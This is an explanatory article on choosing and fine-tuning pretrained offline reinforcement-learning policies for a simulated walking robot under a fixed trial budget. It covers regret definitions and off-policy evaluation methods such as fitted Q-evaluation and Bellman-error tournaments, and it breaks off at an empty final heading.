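# Choosing which pretrained reinforcement-learning policy to deploy under a fixed interaction budget

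## The problem, the budget and the two kinds of regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. At each step it observes a state (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a torque at each motor) and receives a number, the reward, which is higher when things go well. In the classic version the program learns by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, which suits robots and other systems where a bad experiment costs money or breaks something. A team that works this way usually ends up with many trained policies and weak evidence about which is best. It can often also run a limited number of trials on the real system before it must commit to one policy. The problem is how to use those trials to choose the policy.

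Suppose a lab has a two-legged robot, a log of a million control steps from an older controller, and 16 policies that it trained on that log. It has time for 320 trials of up to 1,000 steps each, and then it must install one policy. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies almost exactly this case in simulation, with 16 policies that came from four training algorithms, two batch sizes and two learning rates.

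The lab could give every policy 20 trials and keep the one with the best average. It could estimate from the log alone which policy is best and spend all 320 trials training that one further. Or it could mix testing and training, revising its choice as results come in. Any of these plans can do much better than the others, depending on facts about the policies that the lab does not know when it starts.

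### Policies, returns and logs

A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a neural network that reads the joint sensors and sets the motors. One run of the robot from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the total reward it collects along the way:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return in the real environment, the average the lab would see over endlessly many trials. A single trial gives a noisy estimate of that average.

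*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) defines return as a plain sum of rewards over the episode, while Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues discount later rewards in their formal statement of the problem. This choice can reverse a ranking of policies. Suppose one robot sprints for 3 points a step and falls at step 300, while another walks steadily for 2 points a step through all 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the sprinter collects 900 points and the walker 2,000. With γ = 0.99, the sprinter gets about 285 and the walker about 200. The lab should decide which return it cares about before comparing policies.

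The log is a list of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Whatever produced the log is called the behaviour policy, even if it was a human operator or a mixture of several controllers. Often nobody can write this policy down.

Most offline algorithms use the log to train a critic, a second network that estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. The critic learns from the Bellman equation, under which this value should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the action the policy takes in the next state. If the behaviour policy never took that action there, the critic has no data on it and must extrapolate. Training then pushes the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates for actions missing from the log. A learner with access to the robot would try those actions and correct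 the estimates. Offline, nothing corrects them, and the Bellman equation passes the errors back to earlier states.

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the log and those a candidate would produce. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as training under one distribution and being judged under another. They say an offline learner has to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Distribution shift can make a log nearly useless to an ordinary algorithm. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave a standard online method 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs of a simulated cheetah, and it did about as well as the same method starting from scratch.

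### Why the 16 policies differ so much

Four algorithms fill the pools in the recent work on choosing and fine-tuning together. Each handles distribution shift in its own way.

- AWAC: Nair and colleagues train a critic and have the policy copy logged actions, with more weight on those the critic rates above average.
- IQL, short for implicit Q-learning: Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never ask the critic about an action outside the log; they estimate how good the better logged actions are and copy those.
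- Cal-QL: Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, push the critic's ratings of unfamiliar actions down on purpose, but not below the value of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy.
- ReBRAC: Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise both the policy and the critic for straying from logged actions, with a separate strength for each penalty, and use deeper networks.

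None of these algorithms is a safe default. When Jackson and colleagues ran ten offline algorithms on nine datasets, ReBRAC performed best at some testing budget on five of them and IQL on four, but both lost elsewhere to algorithms that looked weaker. Hyperparameters matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Tarasov and colleagues found that raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital on a set of maze tasks with rare rewards, and that larger batches helped in some domains and hurt in others.

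A policy's performance also depends on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the data. On one of the harder mazes, ReBRAC averaged 60.4 over ten seeds with identical settings, on a scale where 100 marks an expert, and the standard deviation was 26.1. Most labs train only one policy per setting, so a poor score for "ReBRAC with the small batch" may be due to the seed rather than the batch size.

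Policy quality also varies with training length. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes conservative methods of the Cal-QL family as sensitive to the number of training steps, with performance falling back toward the behaviour policy's level or below it after some point. Every saved checkpoint is therefore a candidate. If the lab kept ten checkpoints from each run, its 16 policies would become 160, and 320 trials would allow only two tests of each.

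### Why the training loss cannot pick the winner

Someone training image classifiers can choose between them by measuring each model's error on held-back labelled data and keeping the model with the lowest error. This works because the held-back images come from the same distribution as future ones, so the validation error estimates the error on future images.

The lab needs to know the value of each policy, but, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the return has no direct proxy that can be computed offline. Holding back part of the log does not provide one, because the held-back transitions also come from the behaviour policy and lack the same actions as the training data. The lab also cannot compare the losses of different algorithms, since ReBRAC's critic loss includes a penalty that IQL's does not, and the two losses use different targets.

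It is tempting to look for one neutral loss that any critic could share. The natural choice is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why that fails. Write Δ for the critic's error about the true value at the current step and Δ′ for its error at the next step. The Bellman error is then

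$$\epsilon = \Delta - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta'].$$

Value errors in the same direction at successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 100 has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic whose estimates are off by 1, up or down at random, has the same average absolute Bellman error, even though its estimates are a hundred times closer to the true values.

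Missing data makes the problem worse, because a critic can have zero Bellman error on the log and still have an arbitrarily large value error. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The log contains only one transition, from the first state to the second. A critic that assigns 990 to the first state and 1,000 to the second satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on that log (990 = 0 + 0.99 × 1,000), as does any critic whose values are in the same ratio.

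These are toy cases, but the pattern also held on standard benchmarks. Fujimoto and colleagues found that critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but less accurate value estimates than critics trained by fitted Q-evaluation, even when the data came from the policy being evaluated.

When a conservative method trains for too long, the critic's average rating of the logged actions first rises and then falls, and Kumar and colleagues advise keeping the latest checkpoint at the peak. Their full workflow, which also adjusts regularisation and network size, raised the success rate on two real robot-arm tasks from zero to 70 per cent. The rule only compares checkpoints within one run of one family of algorithms. It can cut the 160 checkpoints to a manageable number, but it cannot compare a Cal-QL policy with an AWAC one. For that the lab needs either trials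 or off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected.

### Four settings, and the one the lab is in

Papers are often vague about how much a method may interact with the real system. Jackson and colleagues sort the possibilities into four settings.

| Setting | What the team trains offline | Trials before deployment | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
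| Zero-shot | one policy | none | none |
| Selection before deployment | a set of policies | a fixed number, to pick the best | none |
| Selection after deployment | a set of policies | none | switching within the set, guided by live returns |
| Offline-to-online | one policy | limited | fine-tuning on new data |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained policy on new interaction with the environment. Jackson and colleagues argue that most published offline results belong, without acknowledgement, to the selection-before-deployment setting, because the researchers tune their settings on the target environment as often as they like and report the final score. A published score can therefore come from more trials than the lab's budget allows, and two published scores may come from very different numbers of trials.

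The lab with the walking robot fits none of the four rows exactly, because it has a set of policies and may also fine-tune them. Jackson and colleagues allow for such combinations, and two papers from 2026 study this one. A later section covers it.

The word "deployment" also has two meanings here. Jackson and colleagues use it for the first time the agent meets the real environment for evaluation, with fine-tuning afterwards, whereas the lab would call everything before the final handover a trial. The distinction matters because it affects whether the reward earned along the way counts. Nakamoto and colleagues judge fine-tuning by cumulative regret, the shortfall from the optimal policy added up over every round of interaction, so a bad week increases the regret even if the policy recovers. That suits a warehouse robot that has to move boxes while it learns. In the lab, a fall during a trial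 uses up one trial, and only the final policy has to be good. Everything below assumes the lab's situation.

### Counting the budget

The lab can count its interaction in episodes, transitions or deployments, meaning the number of distinct policies it puts on the machine. Which plan uses the least interaction can depend on the unit.

Jackson and colleagues measure the budget in evaluation episodes, each of which returns one noisy score, as a real trial would. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues measure it in transitions, with budgets of 160,000 and 320,000. The two units would be interchangeable if every episode ran its full 1,000 steps, but a bad walking policy falls early. If it falls after 100 steps, 10,000 transitions are enough for 100 trials of it or ten of a good policy. Ruling out a bad policy therefore uses little of a transition budget, while in an episode budget a trial of either policy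 counts the same. If a technician has to pick up and reset the robot after each fall, episodes are the better unit, though even they don't account for the extra work a fall causes.

The number of deployments matters when each new policy needs approval, such as a safety review. Giving each of the 16 candidates a short test takes 16 approvals. Fine-tuning one candidate for 16 rounds also takes 16, because each round produces a new policy. With only five approvals, the lab can test at most five candidates, however many trials it has, and must use the offline ranking to choose them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), a longer follow-up to the first paper, connects the problem to theoretical work on learning with few policy switches but does not limit switches itself.

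Testing and training share one budget, whatever unit it is measured in. Fine-tuning uses trials both to gather data and to check whether the new policy is better. In the first of the two papers, each round uses 20,000 transitions, half for training and half for evaluation. At that rate, the lab's 320 trials are enough for 16 rounds of 20 trials each. Testing each of the 16 candidates five times first would use 80 trials, which leaves four fewer rounds for fine-tuning. A team that budgets for evaluation and learning separately will miss this tradeoff and will usually test too much.

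The budget goes a little further if trials serve as both tests and training. An algorithm that learns from old data can train on the transitions from test trials. The returns from training trials also give some indication of how good the policy is, although exploration noise lowers them. Both 2026 papers list using training runs in place of tests as future work.

### Selection regret and total regret

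To compare plans, the lab needs to measure how much achievable value each one misses. Candidate *i*, for *i* from 1 to *K*, has value $v_0^i$ after offline training and $v_j^i$ after *j* rounds of fine-tuning. The sequence $v_0^i, v_1^i, v_2^i, \dots$ gives the values along the candidate's lineage, the series of policies it becomes as training continues. The budget allows *N* rounds. Suppose the lab finally installs the policy that candidate *c* becomes after *m* rounds.

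Selection regret compares pretrained candidates only:

$$R_{\text{sel}} = \max_i v_0^i - v_0^c .$$

Total regret, which follows the definition in Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai's paper, compares the installed policy with the best one that any lineage could have reached inside the budget:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = \max_{i,\; 0 \le j \le N} v_j^i - v_m^c .$$

Adding and subtracting the best pretrained value and the chosen candidate's starting value splits the total into three parts:

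$$R_{\text{tot}} = \underbrace{\left(\max_i v_0^i - v_0^c\right)}_{\text{selection regret}} + \underbrace{\left(\max_{i,j} v_j^i - \max_i v_0^i\right)}_{\text{unrealised improvement}} - \underbrace{\left(v_m^c - v_0^c\right)}_{\text{gain from fine-tuning}} .$$

The middle term is how much fine-tuning could have improved on the best pretrained policy in the pool. The policies and the budget determine this term, so the lab cannot change it. The last term is the gain from the lab's own fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the policy worse, the gain is negative and the regret grows.

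In an invented example, the best value that any lineage can reach is 90, and the best pretrained candidate has a value of 70. A lab picks a candidate with a value of 60 and fine-tunes it to 75. Selection regret is 70 − 60 = 10, unrealised improvement is 90 − 70 = 20, and the gain from fine-tuning is 75 − 60 = 15, so total regret is 10 + 20 − 15 = 15. The lab chose the wrong candidate as measured by selection regret, but its final policy is still 5 points better than the best pretrained candidate without fine-tuning.

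Whether it was the wrong candidate depends on what the others would have done with the same trials. Suppose the pool contained these three.

| Candidate | Value after offline training | Value after the whole budget of fine-tuning | Selection regret if chosen | Total regret if chosen and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 30 | 0 |

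The two regrets rank the candidates in opposite orders. Even the most thorough test of the pretrained policies would favor A, because a pretrained policy's score doesn't show how fast the policy will improve. Real pools will seldom be this extreme, but a policy that starts well won't necessarily learn well.

In both 2026 papers, the formula for total regret subtracts the team's own estimate of the installed policy's value. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the lab's last tests put its policy at 80 when its real value is 75, the formula gives a regret of 10 when the lab has lost 15. The definition above therefore uses the true value, and a lab needs fresh trials of the final policy to estimate that value without this bias. For their results, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues score the selected policies by their mean return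 over 100 runs.

No plan can count on reaching zero total regret, either. The benchmark is the best policy in hindsight over every lineage, each trained with the whole budget, whereas the lab has one budget to share among them. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai illustrate this with an idealised pool in which every policy's value is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, so skill in choosing makes no difference. With 16 candidates and 16 rounds, there are 272 draws in hindsight, counting the pretrained policies, and the best of them lies on average about 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. A lab that follows one lineage sees 17 draws and can expect a best value of about 1.8, so its total regret is roughly one standard deviation even though it made no mistake. Total regret is therefore good for comparing plans on the same pool with the same budget, but poor for grading one plan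 on its own.

### Why a larger budget can mean more regret

The ceiling in the formula for total regret is a maximum over all rounds up to *N*. Raising *N* adds policies to that maximum without removing any, so the ceiling can only stay the same or rise. A plan that never trains can't exceed the best pretrained value. Extra trials make its choice more reliable, but the ceiling can rise further above that value.

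Suppose the lab uses all its trials for testing and on average ends up with a policy worth 66, where the best pretrained policy is worth 70 and the ceiling is 90. Its selection regret is 4 and its total regret is 24. If the budget doubles, the tests become more precise and the average pick improves to 69, but the ceiling rises to 95 because the lab could have done twice as much fine-tuning. Selection regret falls to 1 and total regret rises to 26.

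Bozkurt and colleagues measured this in their first paper. They rescaled every score so that 0 is a policy acting at random and 100 is the ceiling for the given budget. Total regret in percentage points is then 100 minus the score. When they doubled the budget from 160,000 to 320,000 transitions, the score of the best pretrained candidate, picked with perfect knowledge, fell from 79.0 to 75.3 on average over 16 datasets. The score from testing all 16 candidates equally fell from 78.5 to 75.1, even though each candidate got twice as many trials.

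The averages cover very different cases. The best policy pretrained on the log of a simulated one-legged hopper moving at random scored 3.8 at the smaller budget and 2.8 at the larger, so nearly all the useful performance came from fine-tuning. The best policy pretrained on the log of mixed medium and expert runs of a two-legged walker scored 100 at both budgets. No fine-tuned policy in the experiment beat it, and testing without fine-tuning found it every time.

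The gap also depends on the tasks and the pool. In the follow-up paper, with a budget of a million transitions, different logs and a wider set of tasks, the best pretrained candidate averaged only 28.6. In the paper's simulated mazes, the average pretrained policy did worse than acting at random. Cutting the budget to 750,000 transitions changed the best pretrained score only to 28.9, which suggests that most of the achievable improvement had already occurred by then. A lab cannot use someone else's benchmark to tell how well the best policy in its own pool will score, and before its first trial it does not know whether that pool is more like the hopper's or the walker's.

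## Estimating each candidate's value from logged data

Before the first trial, the lab can use off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of each of its 16 policies from the log, which records what followed a million actions. This uses none of the interaction budget. The obstacle, as in training, is distribution shift.

### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance sampling keeps the logged returns and changes how much each one counts. Write μ(a|s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and π(a|s) for the candidate's probability. For *n* logged episodes of *T* steps with returns *G*, the estimate is

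$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\mu(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)G_i .$$

The product is the episode's weight. An episode that the candidate is twice as likely to produce as the behaviour policy gets a weight of 2, and one that the candidate could never produce gets a weight of 0. The estimate is right on average if the lab knows μ and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

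The problem with importance sampling is its high variance. Suppose each episode has ten steps with two possible actions, the behaviour policy takes each action with probability 0.5, and the candidate takes its preferred action with probability 0.9. Each logged action multiplies the episode's weight by 1.8 if it matches the candidate's preference and by 0.2 if it doesn't, so an episode with ten matches has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, about 357. The behaviour policy produces such an episode only once in 1,024 on average, but the candidate would produce it 35 per cent of the time, so these episodes carry about 35 per cent of the total weight on average. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 38 per cent chance of containing none of them.

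A walking trial lasts up to 1,000 steps rather than ten. Over 1,000 steps, a candidate that barely differs from the behaviour policy and chooses its preferred action with probability 0.55 has an average squared weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The lab would therefore need roughly 21,000 logged episodes to match the precision of one direct trial, but its log holds about a thousand. A deterministic candidate is even harder to evaluate this way, because it will almost never choose exactly the logged torque, and a single mismatch makes an episode's weight zero.

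Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard fixes. The step-wise version weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect it. The weighted version divides by the average weight, which reduces the variance but adds a bias that shrinks as the log grows. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators on eight environments and found that combining the two fixes usually worked best within this family. The combination came within 10 per cent of the best estimator in only 4.7 per cent of conditions, against 23.7 per cent for fitted Q-evaluation. They recommend the combination for short episodes and candidates close to the behaviour policy.

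Importance sampling also needs μ, which the lab may have to fit to the logged actions. Fitting μ adds bias, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) points out. A fitted μ can also assign a near-zero probability to an action that was taken, which makes the importance weight extremely large. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits μ to clinicians' recorded decisions and raises every probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001.

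A newer family of methods avoids the long product by weighting single state-action pairs instead of whole episodes. The weight *w(s,a)* is the pair's share of the candidate's visits, with later visits discounted, divided by its share of the log. The candidate's value is the average over the log of *w* times the reward, divided by 1 − γ. This doesn't require μ, but the lab has to learn *w*, and a few huge weights can still dominate the estimate. In its experiments, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) discards any estimate of *w* whose effective sample size is below 5 per cent of the data and caps the remaining weights at 50.

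### Using a value function to cut the variance

Suppose the lab has a rough value function Q̂(s,a) from some regression on the log. Doubly robust estimation starts from the prediction of Q̂ and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. With a single step, the estimate from one logged action is

$$\hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big),\qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

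where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's actions.

Suppose the same two actions as before have rewards of 10 for the preferred one and 6 for the other. The candidate's true value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Importance sampling gives 1.8 × 10 = 18 or 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, each half the time, so it is right on average but has a standard deviation of 8.4. If Q̂ is slightly wrong and estimates the rewards as 9 and 7, then V̂ is 8.8, and the two possible estimates are 8.8 + 1.8 × (10 − 9) = 10.6 and 8.8 + 0.2 × (6 − 7) = 8.6. The average is still 9.6, but the standard deviation falls to 1.

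Jiang and Li extend this to many steps by making the correction at each one, working back from the end of the episode:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad D_T = 0 .$$

The episode's estimate is $D_0$. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to step-wise importance sampling. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is unbiased if either μ or Q̂ is correct.

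Doubly robust estimation removes only the variance that comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of actions. If the robot also slips at random, the formula multiplies that randomness by the ratios, and Jiang and Li show that the variance can stay large even with a perfect Q̂. Over 1,000 steps, the products of the ratios then cause as much trouble as before. Voloshin and colleagues found that a poor estimate of μ can make these hybrid methods less accurate than the value function alone. The lab has long episodes, continuous torques and an unknown μ, so the weights are of little use and it should put its effort into Q̂.

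### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) introduced fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns a candidate's value function by repeated regression.

1. Start with any function $Q_0(s,a)$, for example zero everywhere.
2. For every logged transition, compute the target $y = r + \gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$, where π(s′) is the action the candidate itself would take in the next state. If the episode ended there, the target is just *r*.
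3. Fit $Q_k$ by ordinary regression, with (s,a) as the input and *y* as the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average the final $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the logged starting states.

For a candidate that picks actions at random, step 2 needs an average over its possible actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) samples 64 actions per next state in its robot-arm tasks.

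This invented example is small enough to work out by hand. Each episode has two steps, from a start state to a middle state and then to the end. At each step, the robot can take a short or a long stride. The candidate takes a short stride first and a long one second. The log holds three episodes, γ is 0.9, and $Q_0$ is zero.

| Episode | State | Stride | Reward | Target in round 1 | Target in round 2 |
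|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | short | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| 1 | middle | short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | start | long | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 |
| 2 | middle | long | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | start | long | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 |
| 3 | middle | long | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In round 1 the targets are the rewards. The two long strides from the middle state have targets 4 and 6, so the regression gives a long stride from that state a value of 5. In round 2 every transition out of the start state uses this 5, because the candidate would take a long stride next. The value of a short stride from the start becomes 5.5. Further rounds don't change it, so 5.5 is the estimate. Importance sampling would give all three logged episodes a weight of zero because none contains the candidate's sequence of strides, whereas FQE requires only the separate transitions.

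Each round carries rewards one step further back, so long episodes need many rounds. If γ = 0.99, the reward is constant and the estimate starts at zero, the estimate is still off by 37 per cent after 100 exact rounds and by less than 1 per cent after 500.

FQE also needs data along the path that the candidate would follow. It doesn't need data along the best possible policy's path, which is why *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes evaluation as strictly easier than finding a good policy. Where the candidate leaves the logged region, FQE makes the same kind of extrapolation errors as a critic in training. The policy stays fixed during FQE, so it can't shift toward actions that FQE overestimates. But training has already shifted it toward actions whose values were overestimated from this log, and a similar network fitted to the same transitions is likely to repeat some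 of those errors.

FQE can also diverge. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions that it often did so on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, the method on which Cal-QL builds. The lab should therefore plot the estimates during fitting and discard runs that diverge. *Offline Policy Selection*, a tutorial for the open-source library d3rlpy, warns that the curves usually don't settle, because the targets keep moving, and that ranking policies with continuous actions seems to require some tuning.

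d3rlpy computes two scores from the fitted function. One is the average value at the starting states, as in step 5. The other is the average estimate over successful episodes minus the average over all episodes, for which the user has to set the return that counts as success. A constant error in the estimates cancels out of this second score.

### Running the candidates in a learned model

The lab can instead use the log to learn a simulator, a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The lab then runs each candidate in the simulator a few hundred times and averages the returns. The same simulator works for all 16 policies, whereas FQE needs a new fit for each.

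The weakness of this approach is that the model's errors compound. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a slightly wrong hip angle leads to a slightly wrong torque and then to a state further from anything in the log. Even an error that stays small at each step adds up. Suppose a candidate has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling at each step, but the model predicts 0.3 per cent. Over trials of up to 1,000 steps, the average length is about 632 steps in reality and 317 in the model, so a steady walker's estimated return is about half its true value.

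Choosing the best of several models is also hard. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out that the natural score, the distance between predicted and logged next states, changes when the coordinates are rescaled and is biased when the environment is random. For example, if the true next position is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1. The correct model, which also draws +1 or −1 at random, has an average squared error of 2, so it ranks below the wrong model.

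Unlike the other estimators, a learned model can simulate learning. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) lets an agent learn inside the model and scores its settings by the return it collects while learning. In principle, the lab could simulate fine-tuning this way and roughly estimate how each lineage would do, whereas FQE estimates only a candidate's current value. Errors would compound even more during simulated fine-tuning, though, because the policy keeps adapting to the model.

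### Selecting by Bellman error

Bellman-error methods skip the estimation of each policy's value. They take the critics that training has already produced and look for the one that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Q*, the value function of the best possible policy, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation at every state and action. If a critic is close to Q*, the policy that follows it should be good. Fujimoto and colleagues' examples show that a small Bellman error on the log doesn't guarantee that a critic is close to Q*, so the methods come with extra conditions.

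They must also avoid a bias in estimating the Bellman error. From a single transition, the lab can compute only the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's estimate and the one-step target r + γ max Q(s′,a′). The average squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, which depends on the critic.

Suppose a robot moves from a start state to a left or right state with equal probability, then receives a reward of 10 from the left state or 0 from the right. It has no actions to choose between, and γ is 1. The correct values are 5 for the start, 10 for left and 0 for right. A critic with these values has TD errors of magnitude 5 on every transition out of the start state and 0 elsewhere, so its mean squared TD error is 12.5. A critic with the incorrect values 5, 7.5 and 2.5 has TD errors of magnitude 2.5 on every transition, so its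 mean squared TD error is only 6.25, and choosing the critic with the lower error would select the wrong one.

The usual remedy is to average the targets for each state and action before squaring, but in a large state space hardly any state occurs twice. The batch value-function tournament (BVFT) instead averages over groups of state-action pairs, which it forms using the critics' own values. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proposed the method, and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) made it practical. To test critic *i* against critic *j*, BVFT puts two logged state-action pairs in the same group if critic *i* gives them nearly equal values and critic *j* does too. Within each group, it averages critic *i*'s targets and measures how far the critic's values lie from that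 average. Critic *i*'s score is its worst result over all opponents *j*, and BVFT selects the critic with the lowest score.

This works because if one of the two critics is Q*, then Q* is nearly constant within each group, so averaging the targets removes noise without distorting Q*. In the example, the groups are the three states. The correct critic's targets at the start average to 5, so its error is zero. The wrong critic also matches its average target at the start, but it is off by 2.5 at left and right, so it loses the comparison.

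The lab would have to decide how close two values must be to count as equal. Groups that are too coarse hide real differences, and groups so fine that each holds a single transition reduce the score to the squared TD error. Zhang and Jiang try a range of widths and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size, from 256 for the lab's 16 policies to 25,600 for 160 checkpoints.

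Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES) removes the noise with a regression. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) compute a critic's TD error δ on every transition and train a small network *g* to predict δ from the state and action. Chance variation in δ is unpredictable, so *g* learns only the systematic part, which is the Bellman error. The critic's score is the average of 2*g*δ − *g*², the amount by which *g* reduces the average squared TD error. In the example, the correct critic scores 0 because a well-fitted *g* is zero everywhere, and the wrong critic scores 3.125. The lab has to solve only one regression problem per critic.

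The guarantees for BVFT and IBES require more than FQE's do. One critic in the pool must be close to Q*, and the data must cover an optimal policy's path as well as the candidates'. Otherwise, as in an example from the IBES paper, a critic equal to 100 times Q* ranks actions perfectly but has a huge Bellman error, so the method selects a critic equal to Q* plus noise, however much data it has. The lab cannot check either condition from the log, and it has reason to doubt the one about Q*. ReBRAC's critic includes a penalty for unfamiliar actions, for instance, and AWAC's critic describes AWAC's own policy, which may be far from the best possible. The maximum over actions is also awkward to compute when an action is a set of continuous torques.

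### Tuning the estimators without the robot

FQE has hyperparameters, such as network size, learning rate and number of rounds. Tuning them on the robot would use up the trials that FQE was meant to save, but the choice matters. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* tried 24 FQE settings on each of six environments and found four different best settings. Held-out regression error is not a reliable way to choose between settings, because each FQE run makes its own targets. In the extreme case, a network that returns the same number for every input has targets that are very easy to fit, but its estimates are useless.

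IBES doesn't have this problem, because predicting a fixed critic's TD errors is an ordinary regression. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues train networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out transitions. Cross-validation works as well. This is the strongest argument for IBES, and it could justify accepting the method's extra assumptions if the lab's critics were plausibly close to Q*.

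For FQE, Zhang and Jiang suggest running several settings on every candidate and choosing among the resulting value functions with a version of BVFT that uses the candidate's own action in place of the best one. An accurate value function for a terrible policy gets a perfect score in this test, so the test cannot rank policies by itself. Instead, the lab uses it to pick one FQE run per candidate, then ranks the candidates by those runs' estimates. The test works only if at least one run estimates the candidate's own value function well. This is much easier to arrange than having a critic close to Q*, since the lab can always add more FQE runs.

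The 2025 paper by Liu, Zhao and colleagues replaces the groups with a simpler test, LSTD-Tournament, named after least-squares temporal-difference learning. For FQE runs $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$ on the same candidate, run *i* has the loss

$$L(Q_i) = \max_{k}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} Q_k(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big)\right| .$$

The bracketed term is the TD error of run *i*. It isn't squared, so chance variation averages out. The correct function's TD errors average to zero at every state and action, even when multiplied by any $Q_k$. In the left-right example, the wrong critic's TD errors are −2.5 at left and +2.5 at right, which cancel in a plain average. Weighting them by the correct critic's values, 10 and 0, gives a loss of 6.25, compared with zero for the correct critic.

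Halving the error takes sixteen times the data under BVFT's guarantee but four times with this method, because the selected run's error shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this method on simulated hoppers with altered gravity or noise. Other selectors sometimes beat it, but they failed badly when the true environment changed.

The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament weakens when two runs are nearly identical, as often happens when they differ only in learning rate. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore multiply the TD errors by differences between runs, $Q_i - Q_j$, and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. On the main set of hopper tests, their method had an average value-estimate error of 1.78, compared with 2.46 and 3.09 for two versions of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for the squared TD error. They also ran 60 FQE settings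 in each of 220 cases on four standard simulated robots. The average error there was about 0.6 times the gap between the best and worst policies' values for all the tournament methods, and 0.73 times the gap for the squared TD error. A selector can only choose among the runs it has, and on those robots even the selected estimates were poor. Errors that large can easily change the ranking of the candidate policies unless every estimate is off by the same amount.

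### A procedure for the lab

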